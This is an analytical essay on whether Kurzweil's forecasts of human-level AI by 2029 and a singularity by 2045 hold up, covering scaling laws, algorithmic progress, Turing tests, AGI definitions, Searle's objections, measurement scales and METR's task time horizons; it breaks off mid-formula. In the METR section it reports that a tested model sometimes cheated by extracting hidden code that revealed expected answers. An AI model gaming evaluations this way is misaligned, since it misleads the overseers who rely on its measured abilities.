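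Hoffmann and colleagues also found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text for the computation they used. Their model Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of an earlier model, Gopher, and was trained on more than four times as much text. The two used about the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla did better on most tests. The researchers concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so 10,000 times as much computation calls for about 100 times as much text.

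Cheaper chips don't produce the human writing used to train language models. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that developers would use up the public stock of this writing between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Models can generate more text for training, but whether this helps depends on its quality or on having a way to check it.

### Better methods and more time to answer

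Measures of growth in computation don't include improvements in methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Even halving every 14 months is faster than chips have been getting cheaper, and far faster than the six years Kurzweil gave for programmers' productivity to double.

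When the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a fixed amount of computation does the work of 2.8 times as much after a year. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that training computation was also growing fivefold a year, so effective training computation grows roughly 14-fold a year. The measured growth in computation per dollar for AI chips, 49 percent a year, contributes a factor of only about 1.5. That is about a seventh of the total on a logarithmic scale, and it is the part that Kurzweil's price-performance curve measures. The rest comes from larger budgets and better methods.

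The contributions of hardware and algorithms are not fully independent, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested individual algorithmic improvements on small models. Together they accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation, so it would have looked like a modest improvement on the small machines of 2012. Cheap hardware thus increased the transformer's advantage and allowed researchers to discover it.

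That is a much better argument for Kurzweil than brain scanning, but it doesn't make software progress automatic, since somebody still had to invent the transformer. It also means the eight-month figure applies mainly to the largest models. Methods have improved much more slowly for small ones.

Since 2024 developers have also put large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned from text and gave it problems whose final answers a program could check. This training used no human examples of how to reason, and the model's average score on a mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

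Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different curve from learning to predict text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Performance followed an S-curve with a ceiling. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. A developer near the ceiling therefore needs a better method or different training problems more than additional chips.

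A model can also use more computation while it answers. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74 percent of the problems in the same competition with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring method to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising a score from about 20 percent to 80 percent took either 100 times as much computation when the model answers or 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning. At the measured growth in price-performance, computation gets 100 times cheaper in about twelve years and 10,000 times cheaper in 23.

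The same model on the same chips can fail to solve a problem when given ten seconds but solve it when given an hour, so the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys no longer corresponds to one level of ability. To define a hardware threshold, one would also have to say how long the machine may take and how much its answer may cost.

### What the hardware curve could not predict

The critics underrated what more computation could do. Allen and Greaves thought that the software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that building it from scratch was unpromising because AI research was not speeding up. A year after their article, AlexNet's success in recognising photographs persuaded many researchers to turn to neural networks. The people who built GPT-3 had no theory of cognition, yet in 2020 the model could translate sentences and answer questions after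 seeing a few examples, without separate training for either task. Learning from data is fairly close to what Lanier had mocked, the hope that computers would "somehow become smart on their own".

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems over seventy years, and that simpler methods that could use more computation had eventually outperformed those systems. Anyone who believed this in 2005 had a reason to expect better AI from cheaper chips without knowing what the software would look like.

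But nobody could tell from the price of computation how much better. That depends on b, which researchers could learn only by training networks and measuring their errors. If b had been 0.01, Kurzweil's price charts would have looked the same, but ten times as much computation would have cut the reducible error by only 2 percent, and halving that error would have taken 100 doublings of computation. He published his date of 2029 about two decades before Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent for language models, and he based his schedule for the software on brain research. By 2006 he called that research an "existence proof" and conceded that it had not been a major source of algorithms until very recently. The brain does prove that intelligent software can exist, but that doesn't help predict when people will develop it.

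A scaling law also doesn't predict when a model will be able to do a particular task. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and every one must be right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the calculation 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Steady improvement on the individual steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability, and the fall in average error on text doesn't show in advance which calculations will improve.

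No point on the error scale corresponds to human intelligence, either. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people and models at guessing how passages of text would continue. The people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which could not reliably add two three-digit numbers.

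## What would count as human-level intelligence

The fourth premise is that "human-level intelligence" is a definite level that a machine can reach and pass. In two of Kurzweil's favourite precedents, computer chess and the Human Genome Project, people knew what would count as success and could measure how far away it was, so they could use a growth curve to predict a date.

### Chess and the genome

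A chess computer surpasses people when it beats the world champion in a match. Chess ratings, which are calculated from players' results, also show how far a machine is from the champion. According to figures from one of Kurzweil's talks, reported in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006), a chess computer at Carnegie Mellon University was rated about 2400 in 1988, and the best human about 2800. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

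In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that chess machines were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating hardly changed. At that pace, they would close a 400-point gap in about nine years, in 1997. Kurzweil predicted 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Kurzweil had extrapolated from the ratings, so he didn't need to know how much computation championship chess requires.

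The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the whole human genome within 15 years. Kurzweil often recalls that researchers had finished only 1 percent after seven years, and that sceptics expected the rest to take centuries. But by his account the amount was doubling every year, and going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes only 6.6 doublings. The project announced its completion in 2003. About 8 percent of the genome was still missing, mostly in repetitive stretches, and researchers filled in the gaps in 2022. So it was slightly unclear what counted as finished, but everyone could tell how much of the genome was left.

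An exact criterion is not enough without such a measure of distance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that researchers in his field often know exactly what would count as solving a problem but have no idea how to solve it. Mathematicians could state Fermat's Last Theorem in one line for more than 350 years, but even the best of them couldn't tell how far they were from a proof.

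### The Turing test and the bet with Kapor

For decades Kurzweil's criterion for human-level intelligence was the Turing test. Turing began with a parlour game in which an interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman through written answers. He then replaced one of the players with a machine and asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often as before. He didn't say how long the questioning should last or who should do it. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figures often treated as Turing's pass mark come from a separate prediction. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

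In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London used those figures to announce that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, and a third of the judges believed it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed by the program and expected a long period of dubious claims.

He already had a much harder test in mind. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 at stake for charity. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The judges must not know the people, and every candidate may invent a life story. The computer passes if it meets both of these conditions:

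- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

These rules are far more exact than Turing's, but they don't specify how many trials of this kind the computer has to win out of the three or more in a session. With only three judges, luck plays a large part. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people at all, its rank would be random, and it would quite often fail to match two of the three people. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third has to settle details the rules leave open.

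Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people learn mainly from experience, through having bodies and emotions, and that a machine couldn't acquire this knowledge by reading. Later evidence counts against his view. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants message a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to spot the machine, perhaps because the models were trained on so many descriptions of them.

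*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added 15-minute conversations, in which people took GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time. The result doesn't seem to be limited to English. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in a Finnish-language Turing test were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

None of this settles the bet, because a 15-minute game shared between two candidates gives each of them about seven and a half minutes, and Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on two hours. More time may also help the judges. Among participants recruited online, Llama's success rate was 65 percent in five-minute games and 56 percent in 15-minute games, though a difference of that size could be chance. The bet was still open in October 2025, when forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question on the website Metaculus put the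 chance that a computer would pass by 2029 at 85 percent.

The Turing test is a poor measure of how close a machine is to human-level intelligence. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. Interrogators took it for the human 23 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for GPT-4o, which can write software and explain physics. Llama and GPT-4.5 were both told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With only basic instructions, GPT-4.5's score fell from 73 percent to 36 percent. Growth in computing power can't explain that difference, because both scores come from the same model.

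The interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He and Jones still think that superficial tricks can't explain the whole result, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person who is trying to win. That is fair, but these machines won without having to show much ability in the subjects Turing expected interrogators to ask about, such as mathematics and chess.

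Aaronson warned in 2008 that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to find it was the wrong goal as they get closer to it. That seems to have happened with short Turing tests. A two-hour test with skilled judges would be harder to pass, but the five-minute results don't show how much harder.

### Definitions by work and by ability

Many researchers now prefer the term "AGI". Goertzel chose it over "human-level AI" partly because the human level is hard to define, as Proulx (2007) explains in a summary of Goertzel's paper. Changing the name doesn't remove that difficulty, and AGI itself now has several definitions.

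OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about something people care about, but "most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours spent on them or the wages paid for them. It's also unclear whether physical work counts. If it does, today's systems fall well short, because people still do nearly all the world's nursing, building and cleaning. They are much closer if only work at a computer counts.

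The set of valuable work also changes as machines take it over. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. Machines such as the combine harvester now do most of that work, without being close to human intelligence. When a task becomes cheap to automate, people can no longer earn much by doing it, and "economically valuable work" comes to mean the tasks that remain. A system could therefore improve steadily while the standard became harder to meet.

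A company can avoid the ambiguity by setting a profit threshold. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems capable of earning about 100 billion dollars in profit. An accountant could verify that figure, but a large enough advertising business would also reach it, and a highly intelligent system would miss it if its owners gave the system away.

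In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels instead. They rated how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do, and compared its performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | at least the median skilled adult |
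| Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue a virtuoso, but only at chess, and placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at the emerging level across a wide range of tasks. They did not specify which tasks a general system has to do, and that choice can determine the system's rating. An AI that reached the competent level in general would have a breadth that hardly any human has. An accountant may match the median accountant, but she probably can't match the median programmer, translator and lawyer as well.

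*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a single well-educated adult. Drawing on a psychological theory of human intelligence, the paper divides cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory, vision, hearing and the storage of new long-term memories. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent.

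This gives both a target, 100 percent, and a distance from it. A straight line through the two scores would reach 100 percent in early 2029, close to Kurzweil's date, but it is based on only two models. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so we can't tell from GPT-5's higher score how fast that ability will improve.

Equal weights also lead to odd results. A deaf and blind adult would lose the points for vision and hearing and score at most 80 percent, but nobody would say that Helen Keller lacked human-level intelligence. A system with no lasting memory could score 90 percent and still be unable to learn a job. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this second problem and warn against relying on the total alone.

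Whether GPT-5 counts as human-level depends on the definition. It passed the 15-minute Turing test, where people took it for the human 59 percent of the time, but it scored only 57 percent on the ten abilities.

The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees with all of these definitions about what to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, his measure for one task is roughly

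difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

where the difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already met. He then averages over many tasks. If two systems reach the same skill and one needed a thousand times as much practice, that one is less intelligent.

By this standard, the language models that pass as people look much less human. A thirteen-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. But it is hard to know what to count as a child's prior knowledge. The gap might be much smaller if the child's total should include what evolution built into the brain over hundreds of millions of years. To get around this problem, Chollet designed puzzles, called ARC, that need only a few basic ideas nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting.

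Chollet's definition also fits Kurzweil's argument least well. Cheaper computing lets developers train a system on more examples, which usually makes it more skilful. But by Chollet's definition, the system becomes more intelligent only if it needs fewer examples than before.

### A harder criterion and the same date

Kurzweil's criterion has become more demanding. In 2002 he bet that a computer would pass the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation, and his 2006 talk was still about "Turing Test capable AI". In 2024 he told Science Friday that he had predicted two things for 2029, the Turing test and AGI, "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do". He has told TWiT, a podcast network, that AGI means matching "what an expert in every field can do". In a January 2026 interview, according to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he required expertise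 across thousands of fields.

No human being meets that last criterion, so "human-level" has come to mean something closer to the combined level of all human experts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used a similar standard. In a 2026 conversation that A Letter a Day transcribed, the moderator reminded him of his earlier forecast that by 2026 or 2027 one model would handle anything people can do and match Nobel laureates in many subjects.

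Kurzweil deserves credit for not picking the easiest criterion and claiming in 2025 that machines had met it. He can also argue that the gap between his old and new criteria is small for a machine, since it can read the literature of a thousand fields about as easily as that of one, and copy what it learns. Language models do have broader knowledge than any person, which supports his argument.

Still, the date has stayed at 2029. If Kurzweil had calculated it from the computing power that a particular ability requires, a harder requirement should have pushed it back, unless progress was also faster than he expected by just enough to compensate. His chess forecast, for example, would have changed if he had required the machine to beat the champion after starting without a rook.

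### Searle on behaviour and thought

The philosopher John Searle thought none of these tests could show what Kurzweil wanted. Reviewing *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in 1999, he argued that even if computers did everything Kurzweil predicted, they would not be thinking.

His example was Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, gave each final position a score, and chose the move that led to the best one. Searle imagined a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that stand for board positions, though he doesn't know that. He looks them up and passes other symbols back. If the book is good enough, he wins games without understanding any chess. Searle concluded that if the man doesn't understand chess by following the program, neither does a computer that only follows the program. This was a variation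 on his 1980 Chinese Room argument, in which the man answers questions in Chinese without knowing the language.

Searle thought his argument also applied to neural networks, because an ordinary symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. He compared a simulated brain to a simulated stomach, which can't digest a real pizza. He accepted that people might build a conscious machine from something other than neurons, as long as it reproduced the brain's power to cause consciousness and not just its calculations.

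Searle also accused Kurzweil of using "intelligence" in two senses. In the first, a person is more intelligent than a dog because the person has mental processes that the dog lacks. In the second, a calculator is more intelligent than a mathematician because it gives people better answers to sums. Searle thought Kurzweil was drawing conclusions about minds from evidence only that machines give better answers.

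Kurzweil replied in *Locked in His Chinese Room* (2002) that the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule book. He points out that he understands English although none of his neurons does. He also rewrote Searle's argument, replacing the symbols with the brain's chemical signals. Those signals mean nothing by themselves either, so the argument would show that people don't understand anything.

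Searle had already answered the first point in 1980. If the man memorises the rule book and does all the steps in his head, he is the whole system, and Searle says he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle answered the second by arguing that brains produce consciousness through particular biological processes, which a program doesn't reproduce. So he and Kurzweil disagree about whether understanding comes from how the parts are organised or from what they physically do. Kurzweil's reply is effective against the idea that meaningless parts can never add up to a mind, but it doesn't prove that the right organisation is enough.

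No test of behaviour could settle the disagreement between Kurzweil and Searle, because both allow for a machine that behaves just like a person. They also agree that nobody can prove whether a machine is conscious. Kurzweil expects people to accept machines as conscious once they have acted that way for some years, while Searle thought such acceptance would be irrelevant to whether they were conscious.

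Searle's objection therefore does not affect the 2029 forecast if that forecast is about what machines can do. It is a bigger problem for the merger Kurzweil expects by 2045, because someone about to move part of their mind into a computer would want to know whether anyone will be conscious afterwards, which charts of computing power cannot show.

### Past the line, but when?

Kurzweil has a good reply to the charge that his goal is vague. A machine could be so capable that everyone agreed it had passed the human level, wherever they drew the line, just as midnight is clearly night even though nobody can name the second at which night begins. He took roughly this view in the 2026 interview. He expected systems that year to "remind us of AGI" without convincing people, and thought people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028. "By 2029, I think everyone will accept it," he said.

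The lack of an agreed definition doesn't make human-level AI impossible or meaningless. A machine that can do any job a person can, learns new ones as quickly, remembers what it learned last year and does as well as a person in a two-hour interview would satisfy every definition here except Searle's and perhaps a few that depend on profits. If all of these abilities keep improving, people will eventually build such a machine, and they will disagree only about the year it first counted as human-level.

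Human-level intelligence depends on many abilities that improve at different speeds, rather than on a single quantity. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for mathematics rose from 4 out of 10 to 10, while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. A system can be far above human level in one ability and far below it in another for years. Everyone will agree that it has reached human level only when the slowest of the necessary abilities has caught up, and the price of computing doesn't show which ability that will be.

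The reply doesn't justify the predicted date, either. Twilight is short, and astronomers can calculate when it ends. The doubtful period for AI had begun by 2025, when people started mistaking GPT-4.5 for a person, and nobody has a comparable way to calculate when it will end. Kurzweil argued that even a large error in estimating the brain's computation would move the date by only a few years. To apply that argument here, someone would have to estimate how many times more computation it takes to be an expert in thousands of fields than to pass for a person in a 15-minute chat.

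If price-performance keeps growing at its recent rate, the same money will buy 100 times as much computing in about twelve years and a million times as much in about 35. Bigger budgets or better methods could shorten either wait. But if an ability depends on a method that nobody has invented yet, we have no multiple like these from which to calculate a wait.

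## Whether intelligence can be measured on a scale that grows

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 goes beyond human-level machines, because he expects people who merge with AI to extend their minds millions or even a billion times over. Such multiples make sense for computing power, which engineers can count in calculations per second. They would make sense for intelligence only if we could measure it on a scale with a true zero and units of equal size.

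### Ranking and measuring

Someone who watches runners cross a finish line can rank them, but needs a stopwatch to say how much faster the winner was. Even a scale with equal units may not show whether one value is twice another. Celsius puts zero at the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Measured from absolute zero, it is about 4 percent hotter.

IQ is mostly a ranking rather than a measurement. Psychologists compare a person's test score with the scores of a large sample of people of the same age, then convert the person's rank into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100. Someone who does better than 84 percent of the sample gets an IQ of 115, and someone who does better than 98 percent gets about 130. Psychologists chose the bell curve, and the test answers don't show that the difference in intelligence between 100 and 115 is as large as the difference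 between 115 and 130. Nor does an IQ of 150 mean that a person is 50 percent more intelligent than average. Ranking also limits how high the scale can go. With about eight billion people alive, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195, and a machine that beat everyone would get that score however far ahead it was.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines can have it. But he asks for a clearer definition when the argument involves very large multiples, such as a claim that AI has become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Doubling every two years for fifty years gives about that factor, which is a reasonable figure for growth in the number of transistors on a chip. To apply it to intelligence, someone would have to say what had doubled 25 times.

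### The same progress on three scales

The AI researcher Toby Walsh observes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale, because exponential growth becomes a straight line when we measure its logarithm. The same is true of money, but we can count dollars, so we know which scale is the original and which is the logarithm. We don't know this for intelligence.

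Suppose a program answers half the questions in an exam correctly, and its developers halve its error rate every year.

| Year | Questions right | Times the error rate has halved | Questions per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 75% | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 5 | 64 |
| 10 | 99.95% | 10 | 2,048 |

Progress almost stops after five years when measured by the percentage of right answers, but it is steady when measured by the number of halvings and exponential when measured by the number of questions per mistake. All three columns describe the same answers, and which one matters depends on what people use the program for. Someone playing a quiz would hardly notice the improvement between year 5 and year 10, but a hospital that used the program to check prescriptions would have 32 times fewer mistakes to deal with.

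The choice of scale can even make progress look infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards 1, the value for perfect play. If we measure the same play by 1/(1 − I) instead, the number goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. (If I is the share of right answers in the table, this formula gives the last column.) Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.501 plays only slightly better than one at 0.5.

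The straight line of chess ratings that Kurzweil extrapolated raises the same problem. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) shows that the same progress could equally well be plotted as an exponential curve. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64 percent, whatever their ratings are. If we replace each rating with some fixed number raised to the power of that rating, the ratio between two players' new ratings predicts their results just as well as the difference between their old ones. Computers gained about 50 points a year on the usual scale, which could become a doubling of strength about every two and a half years on the new one.

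The post argues that the usual chess ratings are the natural measure because chess officials adopted them long before this debate and use them to divide human players into classes 200 points wide. That shows what players find convenient, but not that equal gaps in rating are equal differences in skill. A reader objected that we have only an order from worse players to better ones.

According to Princeton CITP, computing power grew by about 60 percent a year while chess ratings, the usual scale for playing ability, rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years. More computation reliably produced better play, but exponential growth in computing power brought only steady growth in ratings.

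### Faster and smarter

Speed does have a true zero and equal units, so one computer can be a billion times faster than another. Hutter argues that being faster is different from being more intelligent. He imagines a simulated world with people in it. If engineers double the speed of the computer, the people think twice as fast, but everything around them, including their clocks, also runs twice as fast. They would notice the change only if they could see our world, which would seem to slow down. Even a billionfold increase in speed would not make anyone in the simulation more intelligent.

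A mind that speeds up while its surroundings stay the same gains more time to think before each decision. A person who thought a billion times faster could do about 30 years of thinking in one second, but an experiment that took a day would seem to last 2.7 million years. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information, however long they think about it.

Walsh makes the point more simply by adapting an example from Vinge, in which a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to relying on speed alone, but developers can also use a faster computer to train a larger network, which may do things the smaller one never could. Many programs, including OpenAI's o1, also find better answers when they have more time. Hutter accepts that this makes it hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.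 The boundary is clear in a simple game like tic-tac-toe, where more speed can't improve the play of a computer that already plays perfectly.

Kurzweil's billionfold threshold for 2045 also measures speed. How much more intelligent the computers would be depends on what their calculations are used for.

### A formula for intelligence

There is at least one definition of intelligence that gives every possible machine a number without comparing it with people. Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure, universal intelligence, is

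Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything it has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
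- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. An agent therefore gets more credit for doing well in a simple environment than in a complicated one, but it needs to do well in a great many environments to get a high score. The weights total no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

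Nobody can calculate this score. To be sure a program is the shortest that simulates an environment, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those may run for a very long time without producing a result, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. There are also infinitely many environments to test. Researchers can estimate the score from a sample of simple environments, but the result depends on the sample and on the programming language they use to measure K, since an environment that needs only a short program in one language may need a longer one in another.

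Even if we could calculate the score, Kurzweil's multiples would be hard to fit on the scale, because no score can exceed 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score. If people scored 0.01, nothing could be more than 100 times as intelligent as they are, and a billionfold increase would be possible only if people scored less than a billionth. Hutter doubts that people are near the top, but says he can't rule it out.

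He also points out that a tiny advantage in the score might have enormous consequences, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. So a limit on measured intelligence would not necessarily limit what machines could do to the world. But a machine could have enormous influence without being enormously more intelligent.

### Many abilities, or one ladder

Kevin Kelly, who had questioned the date of the Singularity, later argued that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking and cannot be measured on a single scale. Nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

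The first of two good replies is that abilities often go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number can summarise many tests without losing too much. Scores on AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems, also tend to rise together from one language model to the next. Abilities need not go together in every machine, as the calculator shows, but the pattern holds well enough for the models people are now comparing.

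The second reply doesn't require a single number for intelligence. If a machine is better than a person at mathematics, writing, planning, persuasion and learning a new job, it is ahead however we weight those abilities. It hardly matters that a squirrel is better at finding acorns. So we can say that one mind surpasses another even if we can't rank all minds. But we can't work out from either reply how many times more intelligent the better mind is.

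Kelly also looked for evidence that AI's ability was doubling at regular intervals, and found only that the resources going into it were doubling. He asked Kurzweil, who described intelligence as a hierarchy and said that we can "add levels linearly because it requires exponentially more complexity" to add each one. This view is sensible and fits both the chess ratings and the scaling laws for language models. But it implies that linear progress requires exponential growth in computing. If each level took ten times as much computation as the last, a billion times as much would add nine levels, and it would still be unclear how much more intelligence nine levels represent.

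### METR's time horizon

Since Kelly wrote, researchers have found a measure of AI performance that does double at regular intervals. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, timed people who completed them, and had AI systems try the same tasks. They then calculated each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing.

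To find it, they fitted a curve that amounts to

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where t is the time a person needs, h is the system's horizon, and β describes how quickly success becomes less likely on longer tasks. When t equals h, the odds are even. If h is two hours and β is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 on a task of half an hour, which is an 80 percent chance, and 1 to 4 on a task of eight hours. The horizon measures how difficult the task is for people. The AI usually finishes several times faster.

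METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why the trend line is an exponential. An exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because the growth has not yet slowed, and small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously.

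The growth has sped up. With a larger set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole period, but every 131 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about 1.5-fold for the price-performance of AI chips.

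The horizons of the best models are less certain than the trend. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40, if those attempts were counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had warned that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks in the 228-task set, so it relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, that is about four months of progress, and the doubling time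 changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But an error that grew with task length could make the doubling time itself wrong. This could happen if METR's longest tasks went to its most capable people, for instance, and the public data don't allow a test of that.

Hours have a true zero and equal units, but equal multiples of hours may not be equal steps in difficulty. METR's formula implies that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is as big a step for an AI as going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, because both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily, so the first tenfold increase added much less difficulty than the second.

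The hours also depend on who was timed and on which tasks. Most of METR's tasks are in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The people METR timed were skilled but lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. The November update also included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

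The difference is also large inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent chance of success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon rose more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. If the gap stayed the same, real work would be only about a year and a half behind the tests.

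### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

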